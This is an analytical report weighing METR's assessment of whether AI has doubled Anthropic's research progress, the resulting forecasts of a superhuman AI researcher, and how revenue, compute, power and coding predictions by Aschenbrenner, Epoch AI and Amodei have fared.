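Anthropic calls the milestone "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe, or expect, overall capabilities progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input.

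Because the threshold specifies a doubling, it is easier to check than a forecast of AGI, but the rest of the wording leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic could cross it just by expecting a doubling, and the link to AI only has to be plausible, which is a low standard of proof. The baseline is more demanding, because it is the fastest rate sustained in the past rather than the usual rate. If capabilities usually rose by 15 points a year on some index but once sustained 18, doubling would mean 36 points a year instead of 30.

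Crossing the threshold is a warning and doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are already dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it an "early warning threshold". METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed it, but agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

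The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the evaluators did not try the unreleased models, and neither asked to nor were offered the chance.

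The records were still valuable because outsiders normally learn about a model only when it goes on sale. With them, METR could see when most Anthropic employees got access to each model, which might be months earlier, and could include models that Anthropic never released.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it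 divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

### From 15 points a year to 29

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title means "Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind". The new rate is 1.9 times the old one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

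On a test with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a series of models that starts at 10% would reach 72% after a year at the old rate of progress and 98% after a year at the new one, assuming that AECI points are worth about as much as Epoch AI's. Faster progress therefore saturates benchmarks sooner, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the speed-up ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. As with Epoch AI's index, the distances between models depend on the assumed curve, so any change in the rate of progress calculated from those distances depends on it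 too.

METR also got only 1.4x when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The public models alone would fit a less dramatic account, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the internal models' scores rule this out, and they do seem to. But dprkay replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched it well.

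Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. Some of their confidence comes from evidence that readers can't see, so readers should probably be less confident in the estimate than they are.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast:

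$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also used this figure for their November forecast. The figure combines a measurement averaged over a year with a guess about the end of that year. METR thought other factors probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025, so AI's share over the whole year may have been below 80%.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. But companies also use computing power to run experiments, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in this use accounts for much of the acceleration. When a company's researchers become able to test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

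The table shows what AI's contribution would be under different readings of the index.

| Reading of the data | Total speed-up | From AI alone, if its share is 80% | From AI alone, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.45x |
| A jump, then a steeper slope | 1.63x | 1.50x | 1.32x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.20x |
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.05x |
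| METR's highest alternative | 2.9x | 2.52x | 1.95x |

Tadepalli's objection rests on Anthropic's incentives, and the company's actual spending on experiments is not public. It is also unclear what should count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments *because* AI had made its researchers faster, someone could fairly attribute the results to AI. Under the policy, though, faster growth in computing power is an alternative explanation to automation, so how those results are classified affects whether the second condition holds.

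### What a doubling would require of researchers

According to Cotra, a company whose models improve twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than that, partly because researchers affect only some of the progress. If half of normal progress comes from bigger training runs, and these keep growing at the usual rate, the other half, which comes from better software, has to go three times as fast to double the total. If software normally provides two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the total.

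Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

If only labour changes, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4x to 9x. Tadepalli uses a version of the formula that gives labour slightly more weight, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of the square root's 0.5. That exponent would lower the range to about 3.5x to 7.4x.

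Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final estimate is about 10x, as if every researcher had ten days to work in each calendar day.

That estimate would fit Anthropic's own informal polls. In October, staff voting with emoji reactions in the company's chat system said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra also works backwards from a doubling, so her result is sensitive to that figure. If AI alone has sped up progress by 1.45x and half of normal progress comes from software, the second step gives a labour uplift of only about 3.6x, or about 2x if the speedup is 1.2x.

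### Evidence on coding uplift

Studies that measure uplift directly do little to narrow this down, because their results range from a slowdown to an eightfold rise in output. Most are about coding, the part of research where AI helps most.

| Evidence | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Experienced open-source developers | 19% slower with AI |
| METR's update, early 2026 | Open-source developers | 1.04x to 1.2x |
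| METR's survey, 2026 | People describing their own AI use | 3x speed, but 1.4x to 2x value |
| Anthropic's survey, April 2026 | Anthropic staff | 4x |
| Code accepted, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic engineers | 8x as much as in 2024 |

The trials are the most rigorous because METR randomly assigned which tasks were done with AI and which without, but they probably understate the current benefit. The 2025 trial used tools that are now far out of date. METR thinks its 2026 result was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a trial that required them to do some tasks without it.

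The surveys, by contrast, probably overstate how much AI speeds up the work. After the 2025 trial, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

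Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between speed and value, which METR (2026) also asked about separately. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of three has tripled her speed, but if she would never have made the chart by hand, the gain in value is much smaller. The median answer for speed was 3x, and the answers for value were no higher than 2x.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in the amount of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the rise still implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x in every standard economic model he tried. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful for AI-written code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

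Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a test for the survey figure. If staff get a 4x uplift, Anthropic should value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, in meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, considered a benefit that large very unlikely in the spring of 2026.

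An uplift of around 2x for mid-2026 seems reasonable. It is well above the result of METR's trials, which used older models, and well below what Anthropic's staff reported. METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 offers some support. If Opus 4.6 provided an uplift of 1.2x, the 1.8x gain from switching to Fable 5 would raise the total to about 2.2x. This is only a rough check, because it multiplies results from different people and tasks.

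### Extrapolating uplift to 20x

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used coding uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolated the amount above one. If uplift starts at $u$ and (uplift − 1) doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a target of $U$ after

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right) \text{ months.}$$

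Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The doubling applies to the uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from mid-August, uplift would reach the target in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to 3.6 months, which would mean reaching it in about 15 months, in November 2027.

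The result depends heavily on today's uplift:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to 20x, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 20x, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 24 | 33 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 |
| 4x | 10 | 13 |

The target matters less. The Automated Coder is set at 32x in the group's full model, and using that figure adds only about three and a half months at the slower pace.

The doubling time is the most doubtful input. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend, then lengthened it again in deference to colleagues who expected slower growth. Small errors in the first survey also change the doubling time considerably. If the true starting value was 1.5x, the gain would have doubled every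 2.7 months.

METR's survey suggests slower growth. Participants thought AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, which means (uplift − 1) doubled about every seven months. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027. At that pace, (uplift − 1) doubles about every 20 months, and going from 2x to 20x would take more than seven years. The answers cover all their work, not only coding, and people tend to be poor at imagining exponential growth, but these heavy users of AI still expected their own trend to slow.

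### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that the threshold has been met. Progress was about twice as fast as before, and METR thought AI was the main reason, so both of the threshold's conditions seem to hold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The baseline is the weak point, because METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It is also unclear how much of the doubling has to come from AI. A 1.7x speed-up from AI alone falls short if AI must provide all of the doubling, but it may be enough if AI only has to be the main cause.

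In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluators said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

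No published measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2x. Anthropic was probably close to the threshold by the autumn, but the evidence doesn't show whether it had crossed it. In its filing to investors, the company still treated the threshold as not yet reached. Because Anthropic applies the rule to itself, it can give whichever answer is more convenient until the speed-up is clearly above 2x.

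### The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project drew a much bigger conclusion on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The AI would have to write code, decide which ideas are worth testing, and interpret failed experiments. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

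METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The forecasters then tried several other methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |
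| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing, because the forecasters got it by discarding the more than 95% of simulations in which AI's speed-up was below 1.7x in November 2026. If the model was that wrong about November, what it predicts after that may be wrong too, and the forecasters had not worked out why it failed. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the remaining simulations gave later dates, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most of the simulations selected for 1.7x alone.

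The other methods agree fairly well, but most of them use Anthropic's data, METR's assessment of it, or both. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early. If Tadepalli is right and AI alone has sped up progress by less than 1.45x, the starting point for the February date is wrong, and the case for 2027 depends mainly on how fast the models' scores are rising. That is still evidence, because models that improve faster for any reason will reach a given level sooner.

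Mowshowitz was surprised that others had not expected this. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning that AI was accelerating their research. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The companies' statements seem to have been more accurate than many outsiders assumed, at least on this question.

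### Bottlenecks and tasks with clear answers

AECI mostly measures tasks with a clear goal and an answer that someone can check. METR warns that progress on less well-defined work may not have doubled. This is a serious gap in a forecast about replacing researchers, because their hardest decisions can't be checked against a known answer. Although staff described "signs of life", METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Epoch AI's October experiment supports this, since its agents failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

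Faster research may also run into limits that don't show up in a year of data. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. That removes one delay, but the experiments still have to wait for chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding, so it is one of the hardest for outsiders to assess.

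In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved his forecast for when AI will automate AI research much earlier, because AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until AI is superintelligent. For that to happen, better AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to produce more progress without running out of computing power, and the progress has to yield better AI quickly enough to repeat the cycle.

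Davidson thinks the past year rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour is nearly useless without more chips, but that a shortage of chips could still start to matter later. The first conclusion assumes that computing power for experiments did not also grow faster. If it did, as Tadepalli argues, labour and chips rose together, and the year is weak evidence about what extra labour can do without more chips.

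### What the next year of data could show

The simplest check is to extend METR's graph to October 2027 using the same method. If the index keeps rising by about 29 points a year, the faster pace is real and lasting, though not compounding. Annual gains well above 29 points would suggest that AI's help is compounding, which the AI Futures Project's full model includes but several of its simpler methods leave out. A return to about 15 points a year would mean that late 2025 and 2026 were a temporary burst, perhaps from Mythos Preview and a few good ideas about training. The benchmarks in the index will have to get harder, or saturation will make progress appear to slow even if it hasn't.

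A deliberate slowdown would make the comparison unreliable. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". If Anthropic did so, its models might improve no faster than in 2024 even though AI was doing most of the research. Observed progress would then be below the company's threshold while the underlying capability was well past it. Nor would this make the 2027 forecast wrong, because the forecast applies only if there is no such slowdown.

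The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher, like that of the Automated Coder, concerns a choice that no company will face, but Anthropic could test a small version of it. It could give a team of its best researchers a project and a fixed amount of computing power for two months, with no AI, and give the same project and computing power to its agents, with no people. An outside evaluator would choose the projects and publish which side did better. Anthropic would lose a lot of research output, since the researchers say AI makes them 12 times faster, but a few such trials would be better evidence about the 2027 forecast than another poll.

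## Revenue, investment and computing power to 2030

Outsiders can't see most of the research inside an AI company, but they can estimate its revenue, how many chips it uses and how much electricity those chips need. Two well-known forecasts that use such quantities are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a $1.5 billion hedge fund on the essay's thesis (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*). Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's report. Both forecasts therefore have links to people who gain if investors expect AI to keep growing.

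### Two extrapolations

Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster (a large group of linked chips) that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. The largest training runs had been growing about 3.2x a year, and he extended that trend from this starting point to 2030. Epoch AI extended a similar trend. The number of operations used to train a leading model has grown 4–5x a year since 2010, and five years of fourfold growth gives 1,024x, so Epoch AI predicted that models in 2030 would be trained with 1,000 times as much computing as those of 2025.

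| Largest training cluster or run | Aschenbrenner, 2026 | Aschenbrenner, 2028 | Aschenbrenner, 2030 | Epoch AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 million H100-equivalents | 10 million | 100 million | $10^{29}$ operations |
| Cost of the cluster | Tens of billions of dollars | Hundreds of billions | Over $1 trillion | About $200 billion |
| Power | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW | About 10 GW |

The largest cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do $10^{29}$ operations.

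The two cost forecasts for 2030 differ mainly because of their growth rates. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the leading cluster was rising 1.9x a year, which would turn $8 billion in 2025 into $200 billion in 2030. Growth of 3.2x a year would instead bring the cost to about $2.5 trillion. Aschenbrenner also assumed that a million H100-equivalents would always need about a gigawatt, although newer chips do more work per watt.

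Epoch AI's power figure of 10 GW is higher than its own growth trend suggests. The largest runs of 2025 used "over 100 MW", and power was growing 2.1x a year. At that rate, 100 MW would grow to about 4 GW in five years. Reaching 10 GW would require starting from nearly 250 MW.

Its revenue forecast, by contrast, is low for the growth rate it is based on. The forecast was that AI companies' revenue would keep growing 2–3x a year and reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $13 billion in August 2025. Doubling every year would bring that to about $420 billion by August 2030, which fits the forecast, but tripling would bring it to $3.2 trillion.

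### The $100 billion claim

Aschenbrenner's most disputed number is also about revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. He supposed that if AI revenue kept doubling every six months, it would reach $10 billion by early 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. At that rate, tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so $10 billion in January 2025 would become $100 billion in September 2026. In March 2026, three months before mid-2026, one scorecard listed this as his clearest miss and gave $60 billion as the highest available figure.

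The verdict depends on whose revenue counts:

| Reading | Annualised revenue in mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $65 billion at Anthropic by the end of July | Missed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $100 billion by July | Met, or a few weeks late |
| All generative AI | About $175 billion in June | Met |

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the figures for Anthropic and the whole industry, and Todd gives the combined figure.

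Aschenbrenner's $100 billion milestone refers to one company's AI revenue, since his essay asks when "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" will reach it. His argument also depends on this reading. Once AI brought in that much, he expected such companies to go all out, "each investing many hundreds of billions (at least)", as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). A company is much more likely to invest that much because of its own sales than because of the industry's total.

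Read literally, the prediction almost certainly failed. Microsoft's AI business had annualised revenue of $13 billion in January 2025, up 175% in a year. At that growth rate, it would have reached only about $59 billion by mid-2026. Anthropic came closer, though it was not the kind of large, established company he had in mind.

The trend behind Aschenbrenner's prediction was much more accurate than the verdict suggests. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion in August 2026, a doubling every 5.6 months. In 2024, revenue grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner's trend line, and afterwards it grew faster. His mistake was to apply one small company's growth rate to a giant company's AI sales.

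The spending Aschenbrenner expected to follow this milestone came anyway. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Alphabet up to $205 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Adding Microsoft and Meta brings the total to as much as $740 billion. He had forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide, but the four companies' total also includes warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI.

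### Checking run rates against the accounts

Most AI revenue figures are run rates (annualised revenue), and they often come from leaks. In late July, Axios (2026) reported a combined run rate of about $120 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, with about 60%, or $72 billion, from Anthropic. That is well above the $65 billion in You and Bye's account.

Figures released before Anthropic's stock-market listing suggest that the lower estimate of its annual run rate in July, $65 billion rather than $72 billion, was probably right. Anthropic told investors in October that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and its November filing gave $17 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). The run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion. If it had risen steadily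 from $65 billion in July, monthly revenue would have been $5.4 billion, $5.7 billion and $5.9 billion, or $17 billion for the quarter. If it had started at $72 billion, the quarter would have brought in about $18 billion even with no growth.

Revenue in a securities filing is hard to dispute because the company is legally liable for it, but the figure still depends on the accounting rules used. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only what the platform passes on. In a hypothetical sale where the customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI would record $80. Profit is even more open to interpretation. Dina reports that Anthropic described the third quarter as profitable on an adjusted basis, but the filing showed an operating loss of $567 million.

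Growth has also been uneven. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). In October alone, its run rate rose by $10 billion to $81 billion, according to a Chinese news item about the filing (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*). At October's pace, Anthropic's run rate alone would pass $100 billion in December 2026. At the slower pace of August and September, it would take until about March 2027. Anthropic warned investors that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*).

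Other forecasters were too cautious about revenue. According to Todd, the AI 2027 scenario put its leading company's revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, little more than half of Anthropic's actual rate. If OpenAI was still above the $40 billion rate it had reached by August, its and Anthropic's combined rate also passed Cotra's December median forecast of $110 billion by the end of October.

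### Chips and electricity in 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a million-chip cluster was nearly exact. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites with satellite images and permits. The largest had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million in July. The computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year, almost the same as Aschenbrenner's 3.2x.

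Epoch AI's list of planned sites suggests that growth will slow. The largest site expected by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which would mean a doubling time of about ten months. If that pace continued through 2028, the largest site would have about 8 million by the end of that year, a little short of Aschenbrenner's 10 million. Companies may still announce larger sites. A training run may also use only part of a site, since some sites are shared, as Colossus 2 is by three companies.

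The same data give a rough test of Epoch AI's own forecast for 2030. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If a run lasts 90 days and uses 40% of that capacity, the number of chips it needs is

$$\frac{10^{29}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 32 \text{ million.}$$

A single site would reach that size in about May 2029 if the record kept doubling every seven months, or in September 2030 if it doubled every ten months. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, so the forecast still looks feasible.

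Power has grown more slowly than computing. The record power for a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together with the seven-month doubling for chips, this implies that record sites do about 40% more computing per watt each year. If that rate held from 2024 to 2030, Aschenbrenner's cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 12 GW instead of 100 GW. This gain in efficiency accounts for nearly all of his disagreement with Epoch AI about power.

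AI's share of electricity is harder to measure because utilities don't meter AI separately from other computing. The median forecast from LEAP's experts was 7% of US electricity by 2030, which is about 34 GW at the current average demand of about 480 GW. Aschenbrenner expected 5% by 2026 and 20% by 2028. In July 2026 AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide. If that meant 20 to 30 GW, and the United States had half, the share Epoch AI assumes in its projections, then American AI was using 10 to 15 GW, or 2% to 3% of the country's electricity.

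Aschenbrenner was therefore probably about twice too high for 2026, but the LEAP forecast may be too low. Reaching 7% by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 20% to 31% a year, while Epoch AI's projections of growth in AI's total power use range from 50% to 100% a year. For comparison, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that the electricity all data centres drew from the grid grew by 22% in 2025. That figure includes older kinds of computing and leaves out sites that generate their own power.

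Epoch AI's estimates that AI will use 1.2% to 2.4% of the world's electricity in 2030 also look low. The higher estimate starts from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and doubles six times, but six yearly doublings reach only 2029, and a seventh would bring the share to nearly 5%. On that path AI would use 80 terawatt-hours in 2026, but even 20 GW running all year would use 175 terawatt-hours, which is already about 0.7% of the world's electricity.

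### Price, belief and secrecy

Revenue, unlike a benchmark, shows that customers find AI worth paying for. But it equals price times use, and the two can move in opposite directions. If the price of AI output fell by 60% while customers used four times as much, revenue would rise by only 60% and understate the growth in use. Revenue can also overstate that growth when computing power is short, because companies can raise prices and earn more without improving their models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, was growing much faster than the supply of computing power (summarised in its *AI scaling*).

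Revenue also lags behind capability. You and Bye separate growth due to better models from growth due to more people adopting existing ones, and they think revenue would keep rising for a while even if progress stopped. Strong revenue growth at Anthropic in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had improved much that year. They also suggest that the 2026 jump may be a one-off, caused by coding agents becoming good enough to sell widely, as happened with ChatGPT in 2023.

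Capital spending is evidence of what executives and investors believe about future demand. They may know more than outsiders, but they can all be wrong, and each company may spend partly because its rivals do. Spending on data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. This confirms forecasts about investment but is weak evidence that AI will do what the investors hope.

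Epoch AI's central forecast may be the hardest to grade, because leading developers no longer disclose how much computing they use to train a model. Outsiders have to estimate it from chips, power and spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes serving customers as well as training. A fair question about $10^{29}$ operations would need to specify which organisation makes the estimate and how to score the result if the estimate's range of uncertainty includes the threshold.

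### How growth could stall

Epoch AI considered four main limits on training runs up to 2030 (power, chips, data and money) and found none that would clearly stop the trend. If one of them did stop it, the signs would differ depending on which limit was responsible.

**Power.** In August 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would likely be possible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first constraint. Few power stations produce 10 GW, but companies can spread training over several sites or generate their own electricity. Dubach reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, which it plans to expand to 7.5 GW. If power became the limit, finished buildings would lack electricity, chips would sit unused, and the single-site record would stop doubling every ten months.

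Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow 2.3x a year, about half as fast as the largest training runs. It thought this was possible because one run used only about 2.5% of the stock. But if runs grow 4x a year, the largest would need about 40% of all AI chips after five years. At 5x, it would need about 120%, which is impossible. Unless chip production speeds up, growth in training computing will therefore have to slow to roughly the pace of production around the time the forecast ends. Chip sales had been growing slightly faster than Epoch AI assumed, at about 2.5x a year. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training computing will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The first signs of a slowdown would be rising chip prices and companies choosing between training a larger model and serving their customers.

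**Data.** Training sets for language models have grown 2.7x a year, and the largest runs could use up all public human-written text before 2030. Epoch AI expects developers to turn to images, video and model-generated text, which works best where a computer can check the answers. *Slowdown After 2028* is less confident, because training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already have. A data stall would appear as smaller benchmark gains from each tenfold increase in computing, especially on work that is hard to check. It would be easy to miss in the figures for chips and power, which could keep rising.

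The capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth in spending depends more on borrowing and outside investors. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its annualised revenue in October. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The company could afford these payments if revenue kept growing at 2026 rates, but if revenue levelled off near $81 billion, it would have to raise more money or renegotiate. Leases would probably be cancelled and loans become more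 expensive months before any data centre failed to open.

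## Predictions about code, jobs and economic growth

AI revenue doesn't measure what happens to the people who used to do the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made or repeated three of the best-known predictions about this between March and May 2025.

| Prediction | Where it applies | Dates | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code, then essentially all of it | Not stated | By September 2025, then by March 2026 | "I think" for 90%, "may" for the rest |
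| AI amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Any work people do on a computer | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70% or 80% |
| AI removes half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and unemployment reaches 10–20% | Apparently the United States | May 2026 to May 2030 | "Could" |

### Whose code AI writes

In an answer about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it.

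| Whose code | Evidence | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Claude wrote 80% of merged code, by a figure from 2026 | Missed, but not by much |
| The leading AI companies' | AI wrote most of it by late 2026 | Probably missed |
| All software | About a fifth of developers didn't use AI at all in 2025 | Clearly missed |

The 80% figure Wiblin cites leaves out scripts that engineers run once and throw away. If AI writes nearly all of those, its share of all code written at the company could have passed 90% earlier.

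An average across the leading companies would combine figures that may not be comparable. One company might count lines of code, while another might count changes that an agent started. The average also depends on whether it includes all of Google or only its AI laboratory, because the rest of Google employs far more programmers.

The prediction is easier to judge for all software. Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey found that 78.5% of developers used AI in their work. If users and non-users produced similar amounts of code, AI could not have written 90% of the world's code that year, even if it wrote everything the users produced. AI Forecast Ledger also marks the prediction as missed, which is fair if "the code" is given its ordinary meaning of all code.

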